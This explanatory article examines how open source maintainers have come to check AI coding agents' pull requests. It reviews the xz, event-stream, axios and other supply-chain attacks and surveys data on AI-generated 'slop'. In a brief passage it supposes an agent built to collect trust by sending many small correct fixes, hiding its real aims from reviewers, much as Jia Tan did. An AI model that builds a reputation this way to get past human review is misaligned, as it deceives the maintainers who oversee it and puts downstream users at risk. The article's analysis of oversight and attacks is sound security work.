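# Unpaid open source maintainers as accidental overseers of AI agents

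## What do open source maintainers do, and how did they come to check AI agents?

Open source software has code that anyone may read, copy and change. A project normally has one or more maintainers, who have the right to accept or refuse changes to it. Some do this as a job, and many do it in their spare time. Anyone else can propose a change, and until recently the people who proposed changes had written them themselves. Since about 2025, more and more proposals have come from coding agents, which are AI systems that can read a project, change its code and prepare the result for submission. Maintainers still decide which changes to accept, so they have ended up checking the agents' work, though nobody asked them to.

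### From pull request to release

Suppose an app uses SwiftTerm, a library for displaying a text terminal, and the cursor keeps landing in the wrong place. The app's developer can open an issue, a public report on the project's page, and wait. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, SwiftTerm's maintainer, Miguel de Icaza (2026), recalls that a few years ago such a report might lead to a fix if the kids went to sleep early and there was nothing left to watch on Netflix.

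The developer can instead fix the bug by making a copy of the project (a fork), changing the code there and opening a pull request, which is a proposed change for a maintainer to review. The pull request shows every line the developer added or removed, along with a description of what the change is for.

Automated tests, often called continuous integration, usually run next. They build the software and try it on cases for which earlier contributors recorded the right answers. A failure is immediately useful, but a pass is weaker evidence because the tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a fix can pass all of them while hiding the real fault.

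Then a maintainer reads the changed lines, works out how they affect the rest of the program, and may ask for a different approach. The maintainer either rejects the change by closing the pull request or merges it, which means accepting it into the project's code. The fix reaches other people with the next release, a numbered version that the maintainer publishes and that other programs pick up, often automatically.

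The maintainer will never hear of most of those programs. Software that uses a library also relies on whatever that library relies on, and so on down the chain. Programmers call the indirect links transitive dependencies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, says in *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) that a single online service can have hundreds or even thousands of them. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reports that how well someone looks after one upstream library can affect many projects that depend on it. Attackers know this too, as the xz backdoor of 2024 showed. A decision to merge, perhaps made by one person, can therefore affect a bank or a hospital that has never heard of the project.

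### Who the maintainers are, and who pays them

Reviewing is only part of the job. Maintainers also answer security reports from strangers and face a constant expectation to merge and ship, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. The Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026) notes that many of the projects modern infrastructure depends on have a small team or one person to do all this, with limited time and money.

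Estimates of how many maintainers are unpaid vary by survey. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers from subscriptions it sold to businesses, surveyed more than 400 of them in mid-2024 and found that 60% were unpaid (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 44% called themselves unpaid hobbyists who would appreciate pay, and another 16% were unpaid and wanted to stay that way. For 24%, maintenance was an explicit part of a salaried job, and 25% had some income from donation programs. The unpaid share was also 60% in the previous year's survey, in which only 13% earned most or all of their income from maintaining projects (Tidelift, 2023).

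A survey by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, found a lower number. *What open source maintainers shared with us* reports that 33% of respondents were unpaid for their maintenance work but would like to be paid, and around 30% were paid too little to live on. The survey reached over 500 maintainers, a third of whom were the only maintainer of their project, according to GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. GitHub's headline graphic shortens the pay result to "1/3 of OSS maintainers are unpaid", which leaves out unpaid maintainers who don't mind being unpaid. The 33% is therefore comparable to Tidelift's 44%, so the gap between the two surveys is smaller than it first looks.

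Every organization behind these figures could benefit from a high number. Tidelift sold a remedy for unpaid maintenance. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and now hosts Tidelift's findings, argues in *Younger open source maintainers are significantly more likely to use AI-based coding* that AI-generated contributions will require automated verification. The Sovereign Tech Agency was planning a fellowship for maintainers, and GitHub was campaigning for a European fund. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but the figures support only a rough estimate of between a third and three-fifths. Tidelift's figures also predate most of the agents' work.

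Firms employ many of the people who work on flagship projects, and by some estimates volunteers now make only a small fraction of the changes to the Linux kernel. The term "unpaid volunteer" probably better describes someone who maintains a small library four levels down in a project's dependencies.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) lists the rewards unpaid maintainers can get from their work, including reputation, job offers, consulting work and paid add-ons. Many of these depend on users reading the documentation or asking questions themselves. In the paper's economic model, a maintainer's reward depends on the number of these direct users, and AI makes people who use the software less likely to engage with the project directly. The paper assumes this effect rather than measuring it. If it holds, agents add to maintainers' work while reducing their rewards. Pay was already a complaint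 in the Tidelift survey. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it, and that 38% complained of too little pay to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey.

### Three routes for an agent's work

**A person prompts an agent and submits the result.** The person may do very little. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes from a maintainer's side how someone can ask Claude for a list of interesting projects, then for problems in them, then for pull requests to fix those problems, without ever having used the software. "AI slop" is maintainers' name for low-value AI-generated submissions, a judgment that people apply differently. Neil attributes the behaviour to recruiters looking at GitHub profiles. Many people who submit this way have better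 reasons. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm now involve AI in some way, and welcomes many of them.

The maintainer sees a human's user account, the changed lines and a description that the agent may have written. The account's public history can help. Neil noticed one contributor whose profile had been almost blank from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. But the maintainer doesn't see the prompt or know whether the contributor read the code before sending it.

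An autonomous agent is a coding agent that acts without a person approving each step. It can find an issue, write a fix and open the pull request while its operator, the person or company running it, is asleep. If the account has a bot label, the maintainer at least knows that an agent sent the pull request. Otherwise, the maintainer may not know whether any human will read the reply. De Icaza found a similar case on someone's fork of SwiftTerm, where an agent had tried to fix all of the project's open issues in rapid succession. The fixes weren't worth merging, and the fork's owner never submitted them.

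**The project runs its own agents.** A maintainer hands an issue to an agent and gets a pull request back. This is common. One large study estimates that close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, have adopted coding agents. The maintainer can see much more of the agent's work in this case, having picked the tool and written the instructions, and can usually read a log of what the agent did. But the maintainer has also become the operator, and is checking work they ordered.

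Maintainers often can't tell whether a person or an autonomous agent sent a pull request from an outside account, and they have little to go on beyond what the sender volunteers. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that senders had disclosed AI use in 14% of the cases that maintainers had flagged as slop, including 1% in which they did so only after a maintainer asked. This figure is a poor guide to contributors in general, because careful people who disclose AI use and do good work would rarely end up in the sample. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, summarizes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers in which about one in five contributors said they never mention AI.

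Maintainers want to know when contributors have used AI. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind Kubernetes and other cloud software, found that over half of its survey respondents thought AI-assisted contributions should always require disclosure, and another 20% thought they should in specific cases. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that 26% of projects in the Linux Foundation survey had no way of verifying AI-assisted contributions. Zorz reports that where there is no rule, maintainers either trust the contributors they know or read the code themselves. Some rely on intuition, and one of the reasons for flagging a pull request in Vanderose's data was "looks AI to me".

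### Why writing got cheap and reviewing didn't keep up

Open source projects once had an unplanned limit on how many changes strangers could propose, because writing even a mediocre change took hours and some knowledge of the project. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes the mailing-list era, when a contributor had to subscribe, learn the local customs, format the patch correctly and explain why it mattered. These steps didn't guarantee quality, but most people who completed them had engaged with the project. The steps also kept out people who would have been useful. Projects spent years making it easier to contribute, and the pull request was one of the things that helped.

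Agents removed most of the effort that was still needed to make a pull request. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, compares the old pull request to something carved out of granite with a chisel. Wiles, an enthusiastic AI user who sits on the steering council of Django, a widely used web framework, thinks most contributors are trying to help but are overwhelming maintainers.

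GitHub's claim that creating now takes less effort but reviewing doesn't is a little too strong. People who use AI told the Linux Foundation that they now write code in about half the time and review it in over 40% less time, and three in four maintainers have AI tools help them check submissions. If these figures are right, review time has fallen nearly as much as writing time. But they are respondents' own estimates, from people recruited through the foundation's newsletters and partner channels, and Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, sponsored the research.

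The savings per task don't account for how much less work a contributor now has to do. Say a fix once took a contributor six hours to write and a maintainer one hour to review. Each hour of the contributor's time then created ten minutes of review. If an agent cuts the contributor's part to ten minutes of prompting, and AI helps cut the review to 36 minutes, an hour of prompting produces six pull requests that take more than three and a half hours to review. These numbers are invented, apart from the 40% saving, but with any similar set the maintainer goes from spending less time than the contributor to spending more. The contributor can also hand the whole task to an agent, but somebody on the project still has to decide whether to merge the result. In the Linux Foundation survey, 64% of maintainers on projects with more than 50 contributors said that reviews now take longer.

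Explaining to newcomers what was wrong with their patches used to help a project later, since some newcomers came back and a few became maintainers. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's review comments into a chatbot and paste back whatever comes out. The explanation then teaches the contributor nothing. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that when fifteen maintainers met at the EuroPython conference in 2026 to talk about AI tools, the conversation kept returning to the loss of human connection.

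De Icaza is nonetheless more cheerful than most. Over the past year, AI-written fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right, and ordinary users can now "send a patch", which was once a half-joking way to brush off their complaints. Better fixes may not be quicker to review, though, because a maintainer can reject an obviously bad patch in a minute but may have to read a nearly right one carefully to find the mistake.

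### In what sense this is oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to understand what the system does and to stop or correct it. Maintainers have some of each ability when an AI agent submits a change, because they can read the change, ask for corrections and refuse to merge it.

The maintainer is often the first person to review an agent's change who has no stake in the agent's success and has the power to reject it. The company that built the model tested it in general but has probably never seen this particular change. The operator may have read it closely (six in ten contributors told the Linux Foundation that they go through AI-generated code line by line and test it fully), but the operator wants it merged. The project's automated tests are independent of the operator, but they catch only problems that the people who wrote them anticipated. In some cases a contributor's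 colleagues may have reviewed the change first, and a project that runs its own agents may have no independent reviewer at all.

This power is limited. Closing a pull request blocks one change from one project. The agent keeps running, and its operator can keep the change in a fork or send the agent elsewhere.

A maintainer reviews a change to find out whether it is good for the project, while an overseer of AI would also want to know whether the agent behaved well. An agent that behaved badly can still submit a good change. An agent told to fix a cursor bug and an agent told to build up a trusted record on as many projects as possible could submit the same twelve lines. The maintainer can't see the agent's instructions, the attempts it threw away, or what else it touched on the operator's machine, and can see its activity elsewhere only when it appears in public under the same account. De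 Icaza found the agent working through SwiftTerm's issues only because he likes to browse other people's forks.

The Linux kernel project asks contributors to disclose AI assistance in an "Assisted-by:" line that names the tool and model they used. A maintainer can learn from this line which model helped write the code, but not what its operator asked it to do.

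## What does the xz backdoor show about relying on a tired volunteer?

Maintainers can't see what human contributors want, either. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, and became one of its two maintainers. Jia Tan then published releases containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran them. The other maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and had said publicly that he was struggling to keep up. His tiredness mattered because he needed help and Jia Tan was offering it. There is little sign that it made him miss a malicious change.

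### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The patch added a small settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin first merged one on 7 February 2022. The project took patches by email, but reviewing them was much like reviewing pull requests.

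In late April an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to merge Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already merged four of the patches. On 19 May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for the delay, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin answered the next day: "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited". He put this down mostly to long-term mental health issues and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project.

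This didn't stop the pressure on Collin. A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June Ens offered sympathy for Collin's mental health issues, then used them as a reason he should hand over part of his work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The formal handover took another six months. Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organization in October, bug reports started going to both Collin and Jia Tan in November, and on 30 December 2022 Jia Tan merged changes directly, fourteen months after the first patch. Jia Tan first published a release in March 2023. Collin says on his page about the incident that he never shared access to the project's main website or his own copy of the code. Jia Tan controlled only what was on GitHub, but could build and sign releases, which was enough to distribute the backdoor.

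Version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, came out on 24 February 2024, and 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. To reach many machines, these releases had to get into Linux distributions, which are operating systems that package thousands of projects. Debian added 5.6.0 to its development branch within two days. Jia Tan emailed a Red Hat employee to get it into Fedora, a distribution that Red Hat sponsors. On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to take 5.6.1, other unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian updated two days later. Collin still suspected nothing, and on 20 March he had proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

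Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, warned Debian and a private security list on 28 March and told the public on 29 March. He had been trying to make his computer run faster when he noticed one program using more processing power than it should, according to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*. By then the backdoored versions were in the Fedora 40 beta and Debian's development branches.

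### Who was behind the accounts?

The emails, merges and releases are all on public record, but claims about who sent them and whether the senders were working together are inference. Fortune (2024) described the attack as probably a state-sponsored operation. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses one name, told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. The care and patience involved suggest somebody with resources, but they don't identify anyone.

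The evidence that the complainers were sock puppets (false identities that make one actor look like several independent people) is stronger, though still circumstantial. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept found that some accounts' encryption keys were created on the day of their first posts or a few days before, though users can create new keys for old addresses. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, from the security company Kaspersky's Securelist, finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens. Molly thought the pattern fitted sock puppets but said it could be coincidence.

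Securelist leaves three possibilities open. A small team may have run the whole operation for three years, or one person may have done so under several names. The third possibility is that Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom a team manipulated in early 2024, in which case Kumar and Ens may just have been rude. The malicious changes went in at hours when Jia Tan didn't normally work, which is one reason to take the third possibility seriously. The activity of the Hans Jansen account is a reason to doubt it. The account first appeared in June 2023 with a change that the backdoor later used, disappeared, and came back nine months later to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version. Cox allows that the change could have been innocent on its own, but together with the account's return it looks like planning from at least mid-2023.

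It's also unclear how much the complaints achieved. Collin had already raised a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, nearly three weeks before Kumar called for a new maintainer, and he kept saying how much help he was getting. Cox says of the pressure, "It worked," but the complaints may only have sped up something Collin already wanted to do. Much of the help Collin received was off the mailing list, which makes it harder for anyone else to audit, as helsleym (2024) pointed out in a discussion the day after the disclosure (*A backdoor in xz*). Collin could best explain why he shared the project. He has been writing an article on how the backdoor got in, which he says is taking much longer than he expected.

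### Projects whose maintainers were asked for the keys

Dominic Tarr gave away event-stream, a JavaScript package, far more easily. He had lost interest in it, and apart from cosmetic edits nobody had updated it for a couple of years, according to the security company Snyk. iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer* reports that it still had over two million downloads a week when somebody called right9ctrl emailed to offer to take it over. Tarr agreed. On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer added a malicious component, which stayed in place until 26 November, according to *Details about the event-stream incident* by npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. The code targeted users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet.

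Tarr was unapologetic in *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He explained that he had written the package for fun, and that once the fun is gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package." He had shared publishing rights with others before, as was common among npm developers, and right9ctrl seemed to be trying to help. Tarr thought users should pay maintainers or, preferably, help maintain what they depend on.

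CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* classes the event-stream attack as a malicious maintainer exploit, and xz would belong in the same class. But Jia Tan worked for over a year to get maintainer access, while right9ctrl got it by offering to help. Tarr had stopped overseeing event-stream long before he gave it away, so he wasn't really a tired overseer.

Two weeks after Freund's disclosure, two foundations that support open source projects said that others were trying the same thing. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (2024), Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam describe similar emails, sent under different names, to the council that oversees the OpenJS Foundation's JavaScript projects. The emails demanded urgent action on "critical vulnerabilities" without identifying any. The sender or senders asked to become maintainers of a popular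 project despite having done little for it, and the council gave them no access. OpenJS also saw a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects outside the foundation.

Nobody has shown what these senders intended, and the foundations relied on the resemblance to xz. If they were attackers, they were impatient, more like right9ctrl than Jia Tan. They also wrote to a council with security policies rather than to one person who felt guilty about the backlog. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam think such attackers exploit guilt. They advise maintainers to be wary of exchanges that leave them feeling inadequate or that they aren't doing enough for the project, but ordinary impatient users can make maintainers feel that way too.

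### Accounts stolen from people who had earned trust

Most of the large attacks since then have skipped the slow work of winning a maintainer's trust. In September 2025, Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), infected more than 500 npm packages. It stole developers' login credentials and published infected versions of other packages in their names, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that some of those packages belonged to CrowdStrike, a large security company. Variants followed, and in one case a single compromised GitHub account led to malware in hundreds of packages, according to Underhill's *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

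In March 2026 attackers took over axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, after targeting its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, for about two weeks. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account at length. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing company chat with fake profiles of staff and of other open source maintainers. They then held a video meeting, during which he installed what he thought was a missing update. It gave them control of his computer and, through it, his npm account.

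The attackers published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Outsiders noticed within about forty minutes and filed public warnings, which the attackers deleted using Saayman's account. According to Datadog Security Labs, another axios maintainer responded first but had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so couldn't shut it out or stop the attackers from undoing fixes. That maintainer contacted npm directly, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

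Google and Microsoft had each linked the axios attack to North Korean hackers, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says*. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which ties the same group, with "medium confidence", to the takeover of two other popular packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025, and to a smaller attack on typo-crypto that March. The evidence is shared code, methods and infrastructure. AWS first wrote that the attackers had deceived a maintainer in all four cases, but in August corrected this to debug, chalk and axios.

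A different group, TeamPCP, was active in the same month as the axios attack. Its campaign started with one stolen credential that nobody had revoked, according to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026). The credential came from Trivy, a vulnerability scanner owned by the security company Aqua Security. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) warned at the time that the attackers had moved on to other open source projects. One was LiteLLM, a library that programs use to reach language models. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* says that malicious versions were available for a little over five hours on 24 March.

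Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this time they used stolen access tokens both to push malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step gives no protection if attackers can approve their own packages.

On 11 May 2026, TeamPCP got into the automated system that builds TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages in six minutes. The attack didn't involve a patient contributor, as the xz backdoor did, and it required no stolen credentials, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The releases carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how software was built. The record accurately identified TanStack's build system as the source, but the attackers had compromised that system.

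### What reviewing changes can stop

AWS sees a "through line" from xz to debug, chalk and axios, because in each case the attackers treated "legitimacy as an asset to be spent once". This is true from the attackers' side, but Jia Tan built up their own legitimacy before using it, while the axios attackers used Saayman's. That difference matters a lot to anyone relying on review.

| Case | How the attacker got to publish | How long the bad release was out |
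|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Offered to take over the package | 78 days |
| xz, 2024 | Earned the right over 14 months | 34 days |
| debug and chalk, 2025 | Deceived a maintainer | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Used access gained in a campaign of credential theft | Just over 5 hours |
| axios, 2026 | Deceived a maintainer | Just under 3 hours |

Review would have done little to prevent the last three attacks, because the attackers could publish directly without opening a pull request. A rested, well-paid maintainer who read every line of every contribution would have been no safer. Better account protection might have helped, and so might giving a second maintainer enough power to lock out the first.

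In the xz case, Jia Tan's early patches were fine, so even a perfect reviewer would have merged them. Merging them gave Jia Tan a track record, which led to the right to make changes without anyone's approval. Part of the backdoor was only in the release files that Jia Tan built, not in the public code, so someone who read every merged change would still have missed that part. The best candidate for a failure of review is a change of 28 February 2024 that quietly disabled a security feature. The project's history lists Collin as the person who added it, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed a subtle error, though Jia Tan may have forged his name.

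Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that, if possible, a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's own. The advice is sensible, but at xz the second developer would have been Collin, who had brought in Jia Tan because he couldn't keep up with the reviews he already had. Many projects also have no second maintainer.

The bad releases in the first two rows also lasted much longer. One likely reason is that a stolen account still has an owner, whose colleagues and users notice strange behaviour, whereas users would have reported a problem to Jia Tan or right9ctrl themselves. Another is that event-stream's malicious code did nothing on most machines, so few people could have noticed it. Five cases can't establish a pattern, and the table leaves out any patient takeover that nobody has discovered.

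Whoever was behind Jia Tan did real work for two years before getting anything for it, and the effort required must have put off many would-be imitators. AWS warns that attackers can now use generative AI to produce plausible project histories and "synthetic maintainer identities", and an agent that sends small, correct fixes to many projects can build a reputation with little effort from its operator. A maintainer who judges such a contributor by its past changes is relying on the same kind of evidence that Collin had.

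### Was the volunteer the weak point?

The usual account of xz treats Collin as the weak point. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* says the attack seems to have involved years of social engineering (manipulating people instead of breaking into machines) against "the lone unpaid engineer in charge". AWS also says it exploited volunteers' trust and limited time. Collin's own emails are good evidence for this. With two trusted colleagues and a shorter queue, he might not have needed Jia Tan, and would at least have had somebody to ask about the pushy strangers.

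A healthier project might have promoted Jia Tan too. Most projects would welcome a contributor who sends good patches for over a year, and Collin wasn't the only person who trusted the account. Securelist counts more than 500 patches from the account to several projects. Schneier quotes a report that in 2021 another project, libarchive, accepted a change from Jia Tan that replaced a function with a less safe one, and that no one noticed at the time.

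The distributions also had chances to catch the backdoor. On 4 March 2024 a testing tool on Red Hat's systems began reporting errors in the new xz. Jia Tan published a supposed fix within days, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. At Debian, a contributor named Thorsten Glaser objected to how the update was coming in and asked the maintainer of Debian's xz package whether they were active and well. An account that Securelist considers a likely sock puppet replied that the named maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years and asked whether Debian could skip the policy debate. Debian took the update that day. Unlike Red Hat, which belongs to IBM, Debian is largely a volunteer project, so in its case one set of stretched volunteers was relying on another.

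Copay's developers did no better with event-stream. They first said that no public version of their wallet contained the malicious code, then confirmed that several did. Among businesses further down the chain, the debug and chalk attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to an estimate cited by AWS. Malicious code can only spread that fast if systems install new releases automatically, before anyone has looked at them.

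The distributions had some excuse, because the xz backdoor was very well hidden and a genuine bug in the same release gave crashes an innocent explanation. But they could have built xz from the public code instead of from Jia Tan's release files, as Arch Linux began doing on 28 March. They could also have compared the two, though the extra files that releases normally contain complicate the comparison.

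The tired-volunteer explanation fits xz fairly well and event-stream partly, since Tarr was unpaid but had moved on. It does little to explain the stolen accounts. CrowdStrike and Aqua Security are security companies with paid staff, and Saayman describes an elaborate deception, not exhaustion. Supporting maintainers is worth doing for other reasons and would probably make a takeover like Jia Tan's harder, but it wouldn't have kept the attackers out of Trivy.

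Companies that use open source code can reduce some of the risk without waiting for maintainers to become less tired. A company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious versions of debug, chalk and axios, and those of LiteLLM in March. It would still have been exposed to the xz backdoor, which went undiscovered for more than a month. Freund found it because he was curious about a slow program and had the time and skill to keep investigating. He was a paid engineer at a company that uses Linux heavily, but he hadn't set out to check xz.

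## How much AI-generated code reaches maintainers, and how good is it?

Across a large group of popular projects, maintainers received only slightly more pull requests in 2025 than expected from the previous two years. The increase was very uneven, though, and at least two projects have labelled hundreds of pull requests as AI slop. The agent-written code that maintainers accept seems about as good as human-written code on most measures, although it may need more bug fixes. But accepted code has already passed the maintainers' review, so its quality doesn't show that complaints about AI slop are exaggerated.

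### The rise in 2025

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) checked whether project records show the flood that maintainers describe. They chose 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars each (roughly, GitHub users' bookmarks) from a directory that helps new contributors find tasks. These projects received about 1.2 million pull requests between January 2023 and December 2025.

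To estimate what 2025 would have looked like without AI, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and projected it forward. They attributed the gap between the projection and the actual figures to AI. The number of pull requests was 6.8% above the projection, and the merge ratio, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged, was 1.06% below it. For one-time contributors, who had submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, the merge ratio was roughly 40%, compared with a projection of about 50%, a relative shortfall of 18.18%.

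The projection has to serve as the control group because AI tools reached every project at about the same time. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth, therefore counts as an effect of AI. The starting date of 1 January 2025 is also somewhat arbitrary because people adopted the tools gradually.

Afroz and colleagues tested the method by pretending that AI had arrived in January 2024 and looking for an effect that shouldn't exist. They found none for pull requests, which is reassuring, but they did find one for issues, so issue activity was already changing before 2025. The results for issues (8% fewer than projected, with a smaller share completed) are therefore weak evidence about AI.

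The merge ratios are also hard to reconcile. The ratio fell by 3.45% among people who contributed more than once and by 18.18% among one-time contributors, but only by 1.06% overall. The overall ratio could fall by less than both of its parts only if the mix of contributors changed, and it barely did. The most likely explanation is that the researchers modelled and weighted each series separately. The fall among one-time contributors is large enough to be real despite this sort of problem, but the 1.06% overall fall may not be.

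The 6.8% increase comes to about 520 extra pull requests a week, or 1.8 for each project. The study didn't measure review time, but if each pull request takes 30 minutes to review, that is less than an hour of extra work a week for each project. This would be a nuisance, but far less disruptive than the DDoS in the paper's title, an attack that floods a server with so many requests that it stops working.

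Most of the extra pull requests, about 497 of the 520, came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once. This group includes trusted regulars, but also anyone who sent two bad patches. One-time contributors added only about 25 a week across all 294 projects, or about one per project every three months.

But few maintainers work on an average project. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the software company Elastic, received 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The increase in the last year, 181 a week, equals about a third of the estimated excess for the whole sample. Reviewing those extra pull requests at 30 minutes each would take about 90 hours a week. Elastic can pay people to do this, and its own staff may have sent many of the pull requests. A volunteer project with the same increase would have serious trouble keeping up, but the average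 across projects would hardly change.

These figures also stop in December 2025. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) estimates that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests to critical open source projects in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025. Pull requests without an agent co-author also rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 over a few months, and AI probably helped with many of those. GitHub acknowledges in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* that the rapid growth in contributions has strained several communities.

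Nobody knows the true share of AI-written code, because counts depend on agents leaving a trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces including bot accounts, signatures in the descriptions of changes, and settings files. They found 28,154 Claude Code changes by bot account alone, and 850,157 when they also used signatures. Both methods would miss an agent's code if a contributor pasted it in and removed the signature.

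### A few projects get most of the labelled slop

Vanderose and two colleagues at the University of Namur searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had called slop, looking for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they were left with 1,786 pull requests in just 76 projects.

Two of those projects account for about 42% of the flagged pull requests. Transformers, a machine-learning library from the AI company Hugging Face, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five. The pull requests to Transformers came from 298 accounts, and those to Click came from 256. Across all the projects, the typical sender had one flagged pull request, although one account had 52. Blocking the accounts that send the most would therefore stop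 only a small part of these pull requests.

The first case dates from July 2024, and no month had more than five until September 2025, when there were 13. The number rose to 50 in October and, after a dip, to 62 in January 2026. It reached 342 in May and stayed close to that in June and July, when the data end.

The total is a lower bound on what maintainers would call slop in these projects. Some maintainers use other words, and others close bad pull requests without labelling them. People also delete pull requests, and seven disappeared after the researchers collected the data but before they read the discussions. The rise is harder to interpret because the term "slop" was spreading too. A project that created a slop label in May 2026 might have been receiving the same sort of pull request for months. Maintainers can also be wrong about who wrote something, and may give the label to a beginner's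 own clumsy work.

The flagged pull requests were typically small, changing 37 lines in two files. Two-thirds linked to an existing issue, so their senders at least claimed to be fixing something already on the project's list. Senders disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of cases.

Of the 1,786 pull requests, 97.9% were closed without a merge, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers merged only 11. The high rejection rate is partly circular, since maintainers tend to apply the label to work they have decided to reject. The closing times also don't measure the effort each decision took, because a pull request can sit for six hours overnight before a maintainer spends ten seconds on it.

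| Reason maintainers gave | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Change was pointless | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Sender's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 48 |

The paper concludes that most cases had no stated reason, but 439 is only about a quarter of the cases. Most of the unexplained rejections also came from the two busiest projects. Vanderose and colleagues plausibly suggest that tired maintainers stop explaining their rejections, but a project may also have a policy of not replying to spam.

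Automated tests could catch some of the problems that maintainers named, such as the build failures in 42 pull requests, but only somebody who knows the project can decide that a change is pointless or makes no sense. Maintainers mentioned suspecting malice in only three cases, though Jia Tan's early patches wouldn't have raised suspicion either.

Neither Afroz and colleagues nor Vanderose and colleagues separate paid maintainers from unpaid ones. Both studied popular projects, so their samples probably don't include a volunteer who looks after a small library and gets four bad pull requests a month.

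### What the AIDev dataset records

Most researchers use the AIDev dataset to judge agents' work in general, not only the contributions that drew complaints. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) across 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). For 33,596 of the pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, it also includes the code changes, reviewers' comments and a timeline of events. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) describes a later release that adds a sixth agent and runs to October 2025.

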